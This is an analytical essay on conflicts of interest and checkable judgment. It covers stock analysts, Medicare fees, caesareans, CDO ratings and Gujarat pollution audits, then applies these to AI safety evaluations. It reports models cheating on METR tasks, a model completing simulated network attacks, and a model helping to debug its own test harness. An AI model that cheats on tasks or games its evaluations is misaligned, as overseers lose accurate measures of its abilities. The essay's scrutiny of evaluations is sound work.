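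In 2002 and 2003, American regulators restricted contact between analysts and investment bankers and limited how banking business could influence analysts' pay. Ohad Kadan and colleagues (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that, after the reforms, affiliated analysts were no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, though they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. If selection alone had caused the earlier difference, changing how analysts earned their pay should have had little effect. But the reforms also kept analysts out of meetings where banks pitched for business, which may have reduced selection. Many banks also simplified their rating scales at about the same time.

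Together, these studies make it hard to attribute all of the optimism to selection, but they provide much weaker evidence that slow feedback allowed it.

### What clients want from a forecast

Clients may care more about recommendations than about earnings forecasts. A company selling new shares wants investors to see a "buy" recommendation, so a bank eager to please it would slant the recommendation first, even if investors could check both equally quickly.

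For near-term earnings, the client may want a low forecast. Earnings of $1.00 a share are a disappointment if the forecast was $1.03 and a success if it was $0.98. In *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004), Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki found that analysts tended to start the year with forecasts that were too high, then cut them to a level the company could beat. The pattern was strongest when the company or its managers were about to sell shares.

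So Lin and McNichols's most reassuring result, that affiliated analysts made ordinary near-term forecasts, does not necessarily show that the prospect of a quick test kept those analysts honest. Some may have been honest, and others may have avoided inflating their forecasts because the client did not want them inflated.

*Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), by Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar, uses this difference to separate sincere from deliberate bias. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should issue both a favourable recommendation and a high earnings forecast. One who wants to please the company's managers has reason to combine a favourable recommendation with a forecast that is easy to beat. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found a large amount of the second pattern, and more of it where analysts had stronger incentives to distort. Some of the slant in recommendations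 therefore looks deliberate, and the laboratory studies of optimism and memory were not designed to detect deliberate bias.

The earnings forecasts fell much as the exam predictions of Shepperd's students did, starting too high and ending too low. But the students were preparing themselves for bad news, while at least some of the analysts were lowering their forecasts so that a client's earnings would come as good news. To isolate the effect of knowing that a forecast will soon be tested, a researcher would need a figure that clients want to be high both five years before the actual figure is known and on the day before.

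## Discretion and checking in paid professional work

Stock analysts have discretion when they rate a share "buy", as do many doctors, credit raters and auditors in their work. If discretion lets financial interest influence judgment, a change in pay should alter discretionary decisions more than clear-cut ones. Doctors make both kinds of decision, so we can test this in medicine. Few doctors would dispute that a patient with a broken hip needs an operation. But a patient with a slightly cloudy lens could have cataract surgery this year, in three years or never, and will probably do what the surgeon suggests.

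### A change in Medicare fees

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays doctors by a formula. It assigns each service a fixed number of units, meant to reflect the resources the service takes, then multiplies the units by a national dollar amount ($37.90 in 2005) and a local factor for rents, wages and insurance. In 2005, a service worth two units earned about $75.80 where the local factor was 1.00 and $77.32 where it was 1.02.

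In 1997, officials merged the 210 areas that each had a local factor into 89. Wisconsin went from eight areas to one. Fees generally rose in the countryside and fell in the cities, for reasons unrelated to how much care local patients needed. The changes were small, averaging a 1.8 percent rise in the counties that gained and a 1.5 percent fall in those that lost.

Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, used the merger as a natural experiment. They used claims from a 5 percent sample of Medicare patients from 1993 to 2005 to compare counties where fees changed with similar counties where they did not. Neighbouring Minnesota, for example, had a single payment area throughout, so rural Minnesota shows roughly what would have happened in rural Wisconsin without the merger. A 2 percent rise in fees led to about 3 percent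 more care per patient, though the response took several years to build up. The long-run elasticity of 1.5 is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.9.

Elective procedures, such as cataract removal and joint replacement, responded most to fees, with an elasticity of about 4. They made up a third of all care but about two-thirds of the response. Elasticity estimates for other kinds of care tended to be around 1, and many were imprecise. Less discretionary procedures, such as cancer treatment and dialysis, responded little. Patients with a broken hip were no more likely to have it repaired where fees had risen, though they did have more office visits.

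We would expect this pattern if money works through discretion, but it can arise without anyone's judgment being distorted. In Clemens and Gottlieb's model, doctors care about both their income and their patients' health. Once surgeons have repaired every broken hip, a higher fee can't lead to more repairs. Cataract surgery moderately benefits a great many people, so a slightly higher fee changes the decision for many of them. A doctor could assess every patient accurately and still do more elective surgery when it pays better.

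Another possibility is that low fees had kept patients from care they needed, in which case the extra care should have made them healthier. Clemens and Gottlieb looked for health improvements among some 800,000 patients with heart disease and found no clear fall in deaths within four years. If anything, hospital admissions for heart attacks rose slightly. These results make serious undertreatment less likely, but the estimates of health effects were imprecise, and insurance claims do not record whether a patient can see better or walk without pain.

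Discretion alone doesn't predict where money will have an effect. Doctors have wide discretion over whether to operate for lower back pain, and the surgery has serious risks and limited benefits. Clemens and Gottlieb detected no response to fees in back surgery or spinal injections, but they did detect one in office visits and physical therapy. Doctors may let a fee influence a harmless extra appointment but not a dangerous operation. However, the estimates for back surgery were too imprecise to show that it responded less than office visits or physical therapy, and among the heart patients an invasive procedure, angioplasty, had an elasticity of about 3.

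Doctors can have discretion in urgent care too. *Physician Incentives and Treatment Choices in Heart Attack Management* uses private insurance claims to compare plans that pay doctors different amounts for the same services. In plans that paid more for invasive treatment, a considerably larger share of patients received it, even after allowing for differences in diagnosis and provider. A heart attack needs treatment, but there is often more than one defensible way to treat it. The influence of pay probably depends on whether doctors have several defensible options, and urgency is only a rough guide to that.

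### Caesareans when the patient is a doctor

Researchers can find that fees affect treatment without knowing which treatments were unnecessary. They often can't tell from the records afterwards, as the American Economic Association points out in its summary of a childbirth study, *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016). The study avoids this problem by comparing mothers who are doctors with mothers who are not. Both groups depend on an obstetrician, but mothers with medical training are better able to judge the obstetrician's advice.

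Johnson and Rehavi used birth records from California and Texas, which together account for almost a quarter of American births. Mothers who were doctors were 7 to 9 percent less likely to have a caesarean than other highly educated mothers. If the other mothers had California's overall rate of 33 percent, the doctors would have had two or three fewer caesareans per 100 births.

The two groups were about equally willing to attempt labour. The gap came from caesareans that obstetricians decided on after labour had begun, when they have the most discretion. Medical guidelines are clear that some conditions, such as a baby lying sideways, call for a scheduled caesarean. They are much vaguer about how long a stalled labour may continue, and monitors give only a rough indication of whether the baby is short of oxygen. A patient in labour also has little chance to get a second opinion.

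Obstetricians who charge by the service typically earn more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth, by about $500 in one estimate and $380 in a more recent one. But about 15 percent of California births take place in hospitals that belong to a health insurer, where nearly all the doctors earn a salary and an unnecessary operation costs the insurer money. Mothers who weren't doctors had more caesareans in hospitals with a financial incentive to operate than in the insurer's hospitals, while mothers who were doctors had the same rate in both after adjustment for risk.

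In Johnson and Rehavi's model, an obstetrician knows exactly which patients need surgery, but can't tell which of them would recognise bad advice. Let π be the extra profit from a caesarean and p the share of patients who are informed. Let d measure how far a patient falls short of needing one. Informed patients refuse an operation they don't need. They also think less of the doctor for suggesting it, by an amount g(d), and would have thought better of the doctor by the same amount for the right advice. Recommending the unnecessary operation therefore earns π from the uninformed patients and costs 2g(d) in goodwill with the informed ones. It pays when

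(1 − p) π > 2p g(d)

Suppose for simplicity that g(d) equals d. If half of patients are informed, the obstetrician recommends surgery to every patient who falls short of needing it by less than π/2. If 90 percent are informed, the margin shrinks to π/18. Unnecessary operations are therefore most likely in borderline cases, where the patient could not object strongly. The range of these cases grows with the profit and shrinks as more patients are informed.

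In this model, the obstetrician knowingly gives bad advice. But the birth records are equally consistent with an obstetrician who sincerely takes an unclear monitor reading as a reason to operate, until a patient who understands the monitor asks why.

Mothers who are doctors may also be healthier, keener to avoid surgery or better at choosing an obstetrician. Johnson and Rehavi found that the choice of hospital and doctor could explain only about 20 percent of the gap. Better health or a dislike of surgery should have given these mothers a similar advantage in every hospital, but the gap depended on whether the hospital had an incentive to operate. If the insurer's hospitals were just more cautious about surgery, doctors giving birth there should have had fewer caesareans too. An explanation based on these differences would have to combine several of them to account for the whole pattern.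 Still, mothers weren't randomly assigned to hospitals, and an obstetrician might take more care with a colleague for reasons other than her medical knowledge.

The knowledge itself seems to matter, since caesareans were least common among mothers who were doctors in the specialties most relevant to childbirth. These mothers and their babies also had fewer health problems than other patients, so they are unlikely to have gone without operations they needed.

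### Ratings above the model's answer

Obstetricians have no formula for deciding what to do when labour stalls. Credit rating agencies have a formula for rating complex debts, but their analysts can depart from it.

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and sells investors slices of the pool. Losses reduce the bottom slice first, so the top slice can earn an AAA rating, the safest grade, even if many of the loans are mediocre. Suppose a bank pools £100 million of loans and, according to the rating agency's model, the top £70 million is safe enough for AAA. The bank, which pays the agency, wants a larger AAA slice because investors accept a lower return on it. If the analysts approve £78 million, they have used their discretion to give the client what it wanted, though they may have had a good reason.

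*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and found that a leading credit rating agency often approved a larger AAA slice than its main model implied. A working-paper version covering deals from 1997 to 2007 reports that the AAA slices were, on average, 12.1 percent larger than the model implied. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs where the model implied the smallest AAA slices.

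An honest analyst could have made such adjustments, because a model leaves out things such as the skill of the people managing the pool, and it makes mistakes. If the model's AAA slice is usually £75 million but only £55 million for one deal, some of the difference is probably error, and it would be sensible to move that deal back towards £75 million. For the same reason, it would be sensible to cut the AAA slice of a deal for which the model's figure is £90 million. Honest corrections of random error should therefore lower the AAA slice about as often as they raise it, unless the model was too strict to begin with.

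Griffin and Tang found the adjustments hard to explain by the factors that might justify them. The agency also later downgraded deals with large upward adjustments more severely than others with the same rating. If the analysts had spotted real strengths, those deals should have held up about as well as the others. According to the working paper, the model's output was more accurate than the agency's ratings.

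The later downgrades are weaker evidence than 916 independent tests would be, because one financial crisis hit many of these deals at once. The pools that looked weak in the model may have held the loans that lost the most value, for reasons no analyst could have foreseen. But those pools had already scored worse in the model, and the analysts had overruled that result.

None of this shows that fees caused the adjustments, since no unpaid analysts rated the same deals for comparison. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* provides some evidence of commercial pressure, because it found that agencies adjusted ratings upward beyond their models when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. A competitor's leniency could be an honest reason to reconsider a rating. But AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P, two of the largest agencies, defaulted more often than those rated by only one, so a second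 rating from an agency that wanted the same client's business evidently gave little protection.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies with better comparisons. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency. The team that monitored existing CDOs made more accurate judgments than the team that dealt with new business, and the difference predicted later downgrades.

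### Pollution readings just under the limit

Unlike the professionals in these studies, the auditors in a trial by Duflo and colleagues had very little room to disagree about the right answer. They measured what industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat release into the air and water. The limit for a boiler chimney, for instance, is 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and anyone with the right equipment can sample the same chimney.

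The Gujarat High Court set up the audit system in 1996. Each highly polluting plant has to hire an auditor, who should visit in three seasons of the year, take samples and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the court required auditors to have technical qualifications and a certificate that lasts two years, and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who files a false report can lose the certificate.

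Plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

To find out what the plants were emitting, Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineers to take the same measurements in the same places, usually within a few weeks of the audit, in visits they call back-checks. The auditors had put 73 percent of particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, but only 19 percent of the back-check readings fell in that range. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59 percent. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

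Part of the gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checks could have arisen without false reporting, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have switched on their filters for the day. But this is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because the back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who took no sample and wrote down a figure just under the limit would miss the clean plants as well as the dirty ones.

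These auditors seem to have made up measurements knowingly, rather than talked themselves into a convenient interpretation of unclear evidence. Companies in the accounting studies knew from a bright-line rule exactly how long a lease could be, and these auditors knew from the legal limit which number to write. Sincere self-deception may need room for interpretation, but an auditor who is willing to invent a measurement only needs to expect that nobody will check it.

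### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half to keep the existing system and the rest to a new one that differed in four ways.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
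| Back-checks | None that auditors expect | Engineers repeat a random 20 percent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The engineers came from colleges that were not allowed to audit these plants, so they had no reason to please the plant owners. Auditors knew that back-checks would happen but not where. If each visit had an independent one in five chance of a back-check, an auditor who made ten visits would have an 11 percent chance of avoiding back-checks entirely. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

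The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent and the average gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checks by nearly 70 percent. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, auditors reported 39 percent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks of the same plants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the trial. Bazerman and his co-authors had argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat firms could report far more accurately when the terms of their work changed, though one of the changes was that they no longer depended on the plant.

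Every plant in the new system got the whole package of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of checking. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail alone. A plant that could still choose its auditor would favour a lenient one even if a central fund paid the fee. An auditor who earned more but expected no checks could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately.

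There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the new system relative to the old one. Accuracy pay is the most likely reason, but it was not randomised separately, and something else could have changed for those plants at the start of the year. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at plants in the old system after learning that back-checks were happening there too.

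Pay for accuracy was probably not enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to the plant and taking proper samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees, but the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the least accurate. On these averages, an auditor who cared only about this year's income would have done better to invent the readings. Many auditors must have had another reason to do the work, such as fear of losing their certificate or their place in the scheme. Similarly, in a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires that Duflo and colleagues cite, higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

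### Cleaner plants

More accurate reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the estimated effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. The regulator's records suggest why: a plant slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

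The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also high.

### The four components of a checkable answer

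The Gujarat trial helps to separate four things that make an answer checkable in practice:

1. An agreed criterion, such as the limit of 150 milligrams.
2. Evidence that other people can obtain, such as a second sample from the chimney.
3. Someone without the stake who actually looks.
4. A consequence for getting the answer wrong.

The existing system in Gujarat already had a clear criterion and available evidence. Everyone agreed on the limit and the method of measurement, and an engineer could have repeated any reading. Yet 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance. These two conditions make it possible to catch a false answer, but they don't ensure that anyone will try to.

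Under the existing system, auditors could officially lose their certificates for false reports, but the threat meant little because almost nobody checked. Checks might also achieve little if auditors learn that nothing happens when engineers contradict their reports. The trial can't show how much the checks and the consequences each contributed, because the new system strengthened both and also ended the auditors' dependence on the plants.

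Someone who checks a professional's judgment can care about the answer without sharing the professional's financial interest in it. A doctor giving birth cares a great deal about whether she needs a caesarean, but she doesn't share the obstetrician's interest in operating. A second rating agency that wants the same clients' business, however, has the same interest as the first.

Other professions can't always copy the back-checks. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure again, but nobody can repeat a labour to see whether it would have ended safely without surgery. A second obstetrician could review the records, but would face the same vague guidelines and unclear monitor trace. A reviewer could compare a CDO's rating with the model's output straight away, but that would show only how much the analysts adjusted the rating, not whether they had a good reason.

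Even in Gujarat, the back-checks covered only part of the auditors' work. Auditors also advise each plant on how to reduce its pollution, but the accuracy payments depended only on the readings. An auditor could report every reading correctly and still recommend the cheap repair the plant's owner wanted.

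## Which AI safety findings can be checked

AI companies do much of the safety testing of their own models, as if the plants in Gujarat had measured their own emissions. A company that finds its model dangerous may have to pay for stronger safeguards or turn away some customers. The experiments on auditors, doctors and advisers don't measure how far this financial interest sways anyone at an AI company. But they suggest that it can more easily sway findings that outsiders can't test.

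A developer publishes many of its safety findings in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, is more than 200 pages long. It covers both what the model can do, such as write software or help a biologist plan an experiment, and what it tends to do, such as refuse harmful requests.

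Some findings determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. In the Opus 4.6 card, the threshold for AI research was the ability to "fully automate" the job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. That wording leaves room for judgment, so it is closer to "the major part" of a crane's life than to 75 percent of it.

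Outside organisations also test AI models. They include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body; METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task a model can complete; and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests. The table ranks some findings from these organisations and from developers, from most to least checkable. The ranking is approximate, especially in the lower half.

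| Finding | Criterion | Evidence | Feedback | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview can complete a simulated network attack | Clear | Strong, within the simulation | Within days | Little |
| GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 | Clear once the set-up is fixed | Strong | Within days | Choice of set-up |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Clear except for cheating | Weak for very long tasks | Within days | How to count cheating |
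| Claude Opus 4.6 can't replace an entry-level researcher | Partly clear | Staff opinion and some usage data | Months | Wide |
| Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research | Depends on the meaning of "leads" | Ratings by Anthropic's own models | Little from outside | Wide |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of research | A number, but hard to measure | Internal measures | Months or years | Wide |
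| Claude Opus 5.5 lacks the abilities in the novel-weapons threshold | Vague | Indirect tests | Perhaps never | Wide |
| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low" | Vague | A chain of arguments | Perhaps never | Very wide |

### A simulated break-in

AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker can take over in 32 steps. A model either completes the attack or doesn't. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the Anthropic model as a step up from earlier ones. The Decoder reported in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* that it was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

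In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A single success shows that a model can complete the attack, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it will succeed. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. The rise from three successes to six could easily be chance (p is about 0.37), although the success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely.

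The simulated networks also had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the finding doesn't show whether Mythos Preview could take over a well-defended company. Financial interest can distort judgment more easily on that question than on the count of completed attacks.

Failure would have been harder to interpret than success. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. It might also succeed with better instructions or tools, and AISI points out that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model. It is therefore easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't, and a developer would usually prefer a safety test to find that it can't.

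### Numbers that depend on the scoring

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Eight hours is beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

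Each rule has reasonable arguments for it. A customer who wants finished work gets nothing useful from a cheat, so it makes sense to count cheating as a failure. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so a researcher worried about hidden ability would not want to record it as unable.

The developer can benefit from a long horizon when selling the model to businesses and from a short one when trying to show that it isn't yet dangerous. METR published all three numbers instead of choosing one. It had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three numbers exceed that limit.

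The ARC-AGI-3 test raises a similar problem without any cheating. A model takes the test through a harness, software that passes it information and carries out its moves. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the fair score for comparing Astra with other models, but someone who wants to know the most Astra can do has good reason to prefer the 99.9 percent score.

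The choice of software can also move a model across a safety threshold. In one test, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about eight hours to achieve a 200-fold speedup and about forty hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The model's best result was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard software, just below the eight-hour level, and 427-fold with an experimental version, above the forty-hour level.

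Companies sometimes report the less flattering number. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4 percent on a test of work in a computer terminal. Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5 percent with the same software it used for Opus, and at 64.7 percent with OpenAI's own software. Anthropic put the higher figure in its summary table, which reduced its lead from almost eight points to less than one. If it had used the lower figure, a reader could easily have noticed, because OpenAI publishes results too.

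### What "cannot rule out" means

When a developer says it "cannot rule out" that a model has a dangerous ability, it means that its evidence doesn't exclude the possibility, which is a weaker claim than saying the model has the ability.

The phrase makes most sense alongside a rule-out test, which is easier than the dangerous task itself. Any model capable of the dangerous task should pass, so failure is reassuring, but a model can also pass without being capable of the task. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has reached a threshold. Every model that has reached it passes the test, and so do 30 percent of those that haven't. A model that fails has not reached the threshold, while one that passes has a 45 percent chance of having reached it.

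Anthropic had a test of its models' ability to do AI research. If a model scored below 0.6, Anthropic could be confident that it had not reached the capability threshold, and the company planned to look more closely at any model that scored higher. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124.

Once a model has passed, the wording of the finding depends on whether the company has to prove that the model has the ability or that it lacks it. At 45 percent, one company could write that it "cannot rule out" the ability and another that it has "no proof" of it. Both statements would be true, much as "probable" can describe both a 55 and a 70 percent chance of repayment. A company that assumes the model has the ability until shown otherwise has less to gain from leaving the question open.

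OpenAI took the more cautious approach with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the level above "High" for hacking ability in its safety policy, Reuters reported. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first model at that level. It also said it would limit the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, so it could not sell them widely.

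OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra's hacking ability counts against the idea that AI companies just reach whatever conclusion is most profitable. Financial interest might still have had some influence, since the rating also signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful. Evidence about hacking is also harder to explain away than most, because a break-in either works or fails. If OpenAI had called Astra safe in this respect and outside testers had then used it to break into well-defended systems, the mistake would soon have been obvious. The finding therefore fits the theory that strong evidence limits bias, but one case can't rule out that OpenAI would have reported bad news whatever the evidence.

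### Sixteen members of staff

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer rely on tests to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the AI research threshold, because the model had done so well on most of them. Anthropic therefore based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff.

The survey asked whether three months of improvements to the tools around Opus 4.6 would more likely than not make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely. Three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

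Anthropic contacted the five who had given the inconvenient answer. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with it, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could be made into such a replacement.

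Querying inconsistent answers was reasonable, but Anthropic describes no similar conversation with the other eleven, some of whom may have had a stricter threshold in mind. Correcting mistakes only among the people who said yes can reduce the number of yeses but can't increase it. Kunda described the same pattern in readers who looked harder for flaws in research they disliked. An employee whose employer asks them to explain a surprising answer may also take the question as a hint that they got it wrong.

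Anthropic set no cut-off before the survey. It expected a model over the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" from staff across most or all kinds of work. Five out of 16 might not have counted as many, so the follow-up may have changed the headline number without changing the finding, but this is impossible to know without a cut-off.

Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, but this one included staff from general research and infrastructure roles. Anthropic explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. On average, the 16 respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 152 percent. This was less than in the earlier surveys, presumably in part because the respondents were different.

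Besides staff opinion, Anthropic considered how its employees used the model, and found a significant number of real tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Those failures are easier to check than a forecast about the next three months, although outsiders would need access to the company's internal work to do so.

Anthropic disclosed the weakness of its case by publishing the original split of 11, 3 and 2 and calling the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also prepared the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, so it had less to gain from a favourable answer.

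In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process for judging such models was "breaking down". He noted that AISI had tested an early version of the model for only three working days. In *Claude Opus 5*, written when that model came out in July, he complained that the autonomy tests were still saturated and that Anthropic was going on "vibes".

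Even the saturated tests may not have been independent, because Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to find faults in the software that was testing it. Anthropic disclosed this and considered the risk small because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals of its own. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who credited the company for publishing so much detail but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for outside evaluators with real authority.

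### A doubling in the pace of research

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reported that the model was far from substituting for the company's researchers, and that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

Even when the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, someone has to decide how long a rise must last to be "sustained", how to measure the pace, and how much of the increase is due to AI. Suppose a company progresses 2.6 times as fast as before, but has also hired more people and bought more computers. If those additions explain a 1.2-fold increase, AI accounts for a factor of about 2.2, which is above the threshold. If they explain a 1.4-fold increase, AI accounts for about 1.9, which is below it. Nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. The tax practitioners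 who faced a numerical threshold had similar freedom, and used it by reinterpreting the evidence.

Staff estimates of how much faster they work don't establish how much faster their projects progress. The median estimate in the Opus 4.6 survey was a productivity gain of 100 percent, or double the output per person. But if researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to finish, doubling the speed of the other half makes the whole project only a third faster.

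Anthropic added that external testing had produced findings consistent with its own. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days to assess whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic or would now do so. METR was not paid for this work, which removed one of the pressures an ordinary auditor faces. But Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, and METR said it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold. Anthropic's description of the findings as "consistent" therefore does not mean that METR had checked the doubling.

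Anthropic has also tried to measure automation more directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

A rating model has no financial stake in whether the figure is high or low, but Anthropic trained it and chose its instructions, and it may share blind spots with the model whose work it is rating. The boundary between leading and assisting is also vague. If a researcher suggests an experiment, and Claude designs it, runs it and writes up the result, two careful people could disagree about who led. The back-checks in Gujarat suggest that people with no stake in Anthropic should rate a random sample of the same work, using a definition they agreed on beforehand. They would need access to confidential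 research.

### Weapons that nobody can test

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

It would be irresponsible to test whether a model helps people make a novel weapon by asking them to make one, so researchers use safer substitutes. To test Opus 4.6, Anthropic recruited 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology and gave them up to 20 hours to plan new biological procedures. Some could use the model, and the rest had only the internet. Expert graders gave the group with the model about twice as many points, but they did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

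Anthropic's criterion, registered in advance, required a significant difference between the groups and at least some complete successes. This left Anthropic less freedom than deciding afterwards what would have been alarming. But if ten of the 20 people had the model and none succeeded completely, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, just as it could after ten failed attacks on AISI's network. The graders also had to predict whether a plan would work, since nobody carried one out.

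In a second trial, experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted critical failures, out of a possible 18, that would stop the instructions from working. Anthropic had previously regarded an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after more analysis and advice from experts, saying this better reflected the difficulty of turning instructions into laboratory work.

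The people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which put the model on the safe side of both thresholds. However, a later model that averaged 3 would have crossed the old threshold but won't cross the new one. The experts may well have been right about the laboratory, but a company that changes its criterion while its models are improving is in a weaker position than the participants in *Constructed Criteria* who had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

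The trials are also hard to compare over time. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using the newer model, but they had four days instead of three.

Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. It had already identified weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying for CB-2, and it found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. A list from an earlier model makes it harder to invent a convenient reason to disqualify the new one. The judgment still depends on how many of the weaknesses a model could overcome before Anthropic stopped considering the rest disqualifying.

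Even if better tests measured a model's help with a virus exactly, they might not show how much that help would matter to a terrorist. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it had only a limited understanding of who might build such weapons and what help they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

### From test scores to "low" risk

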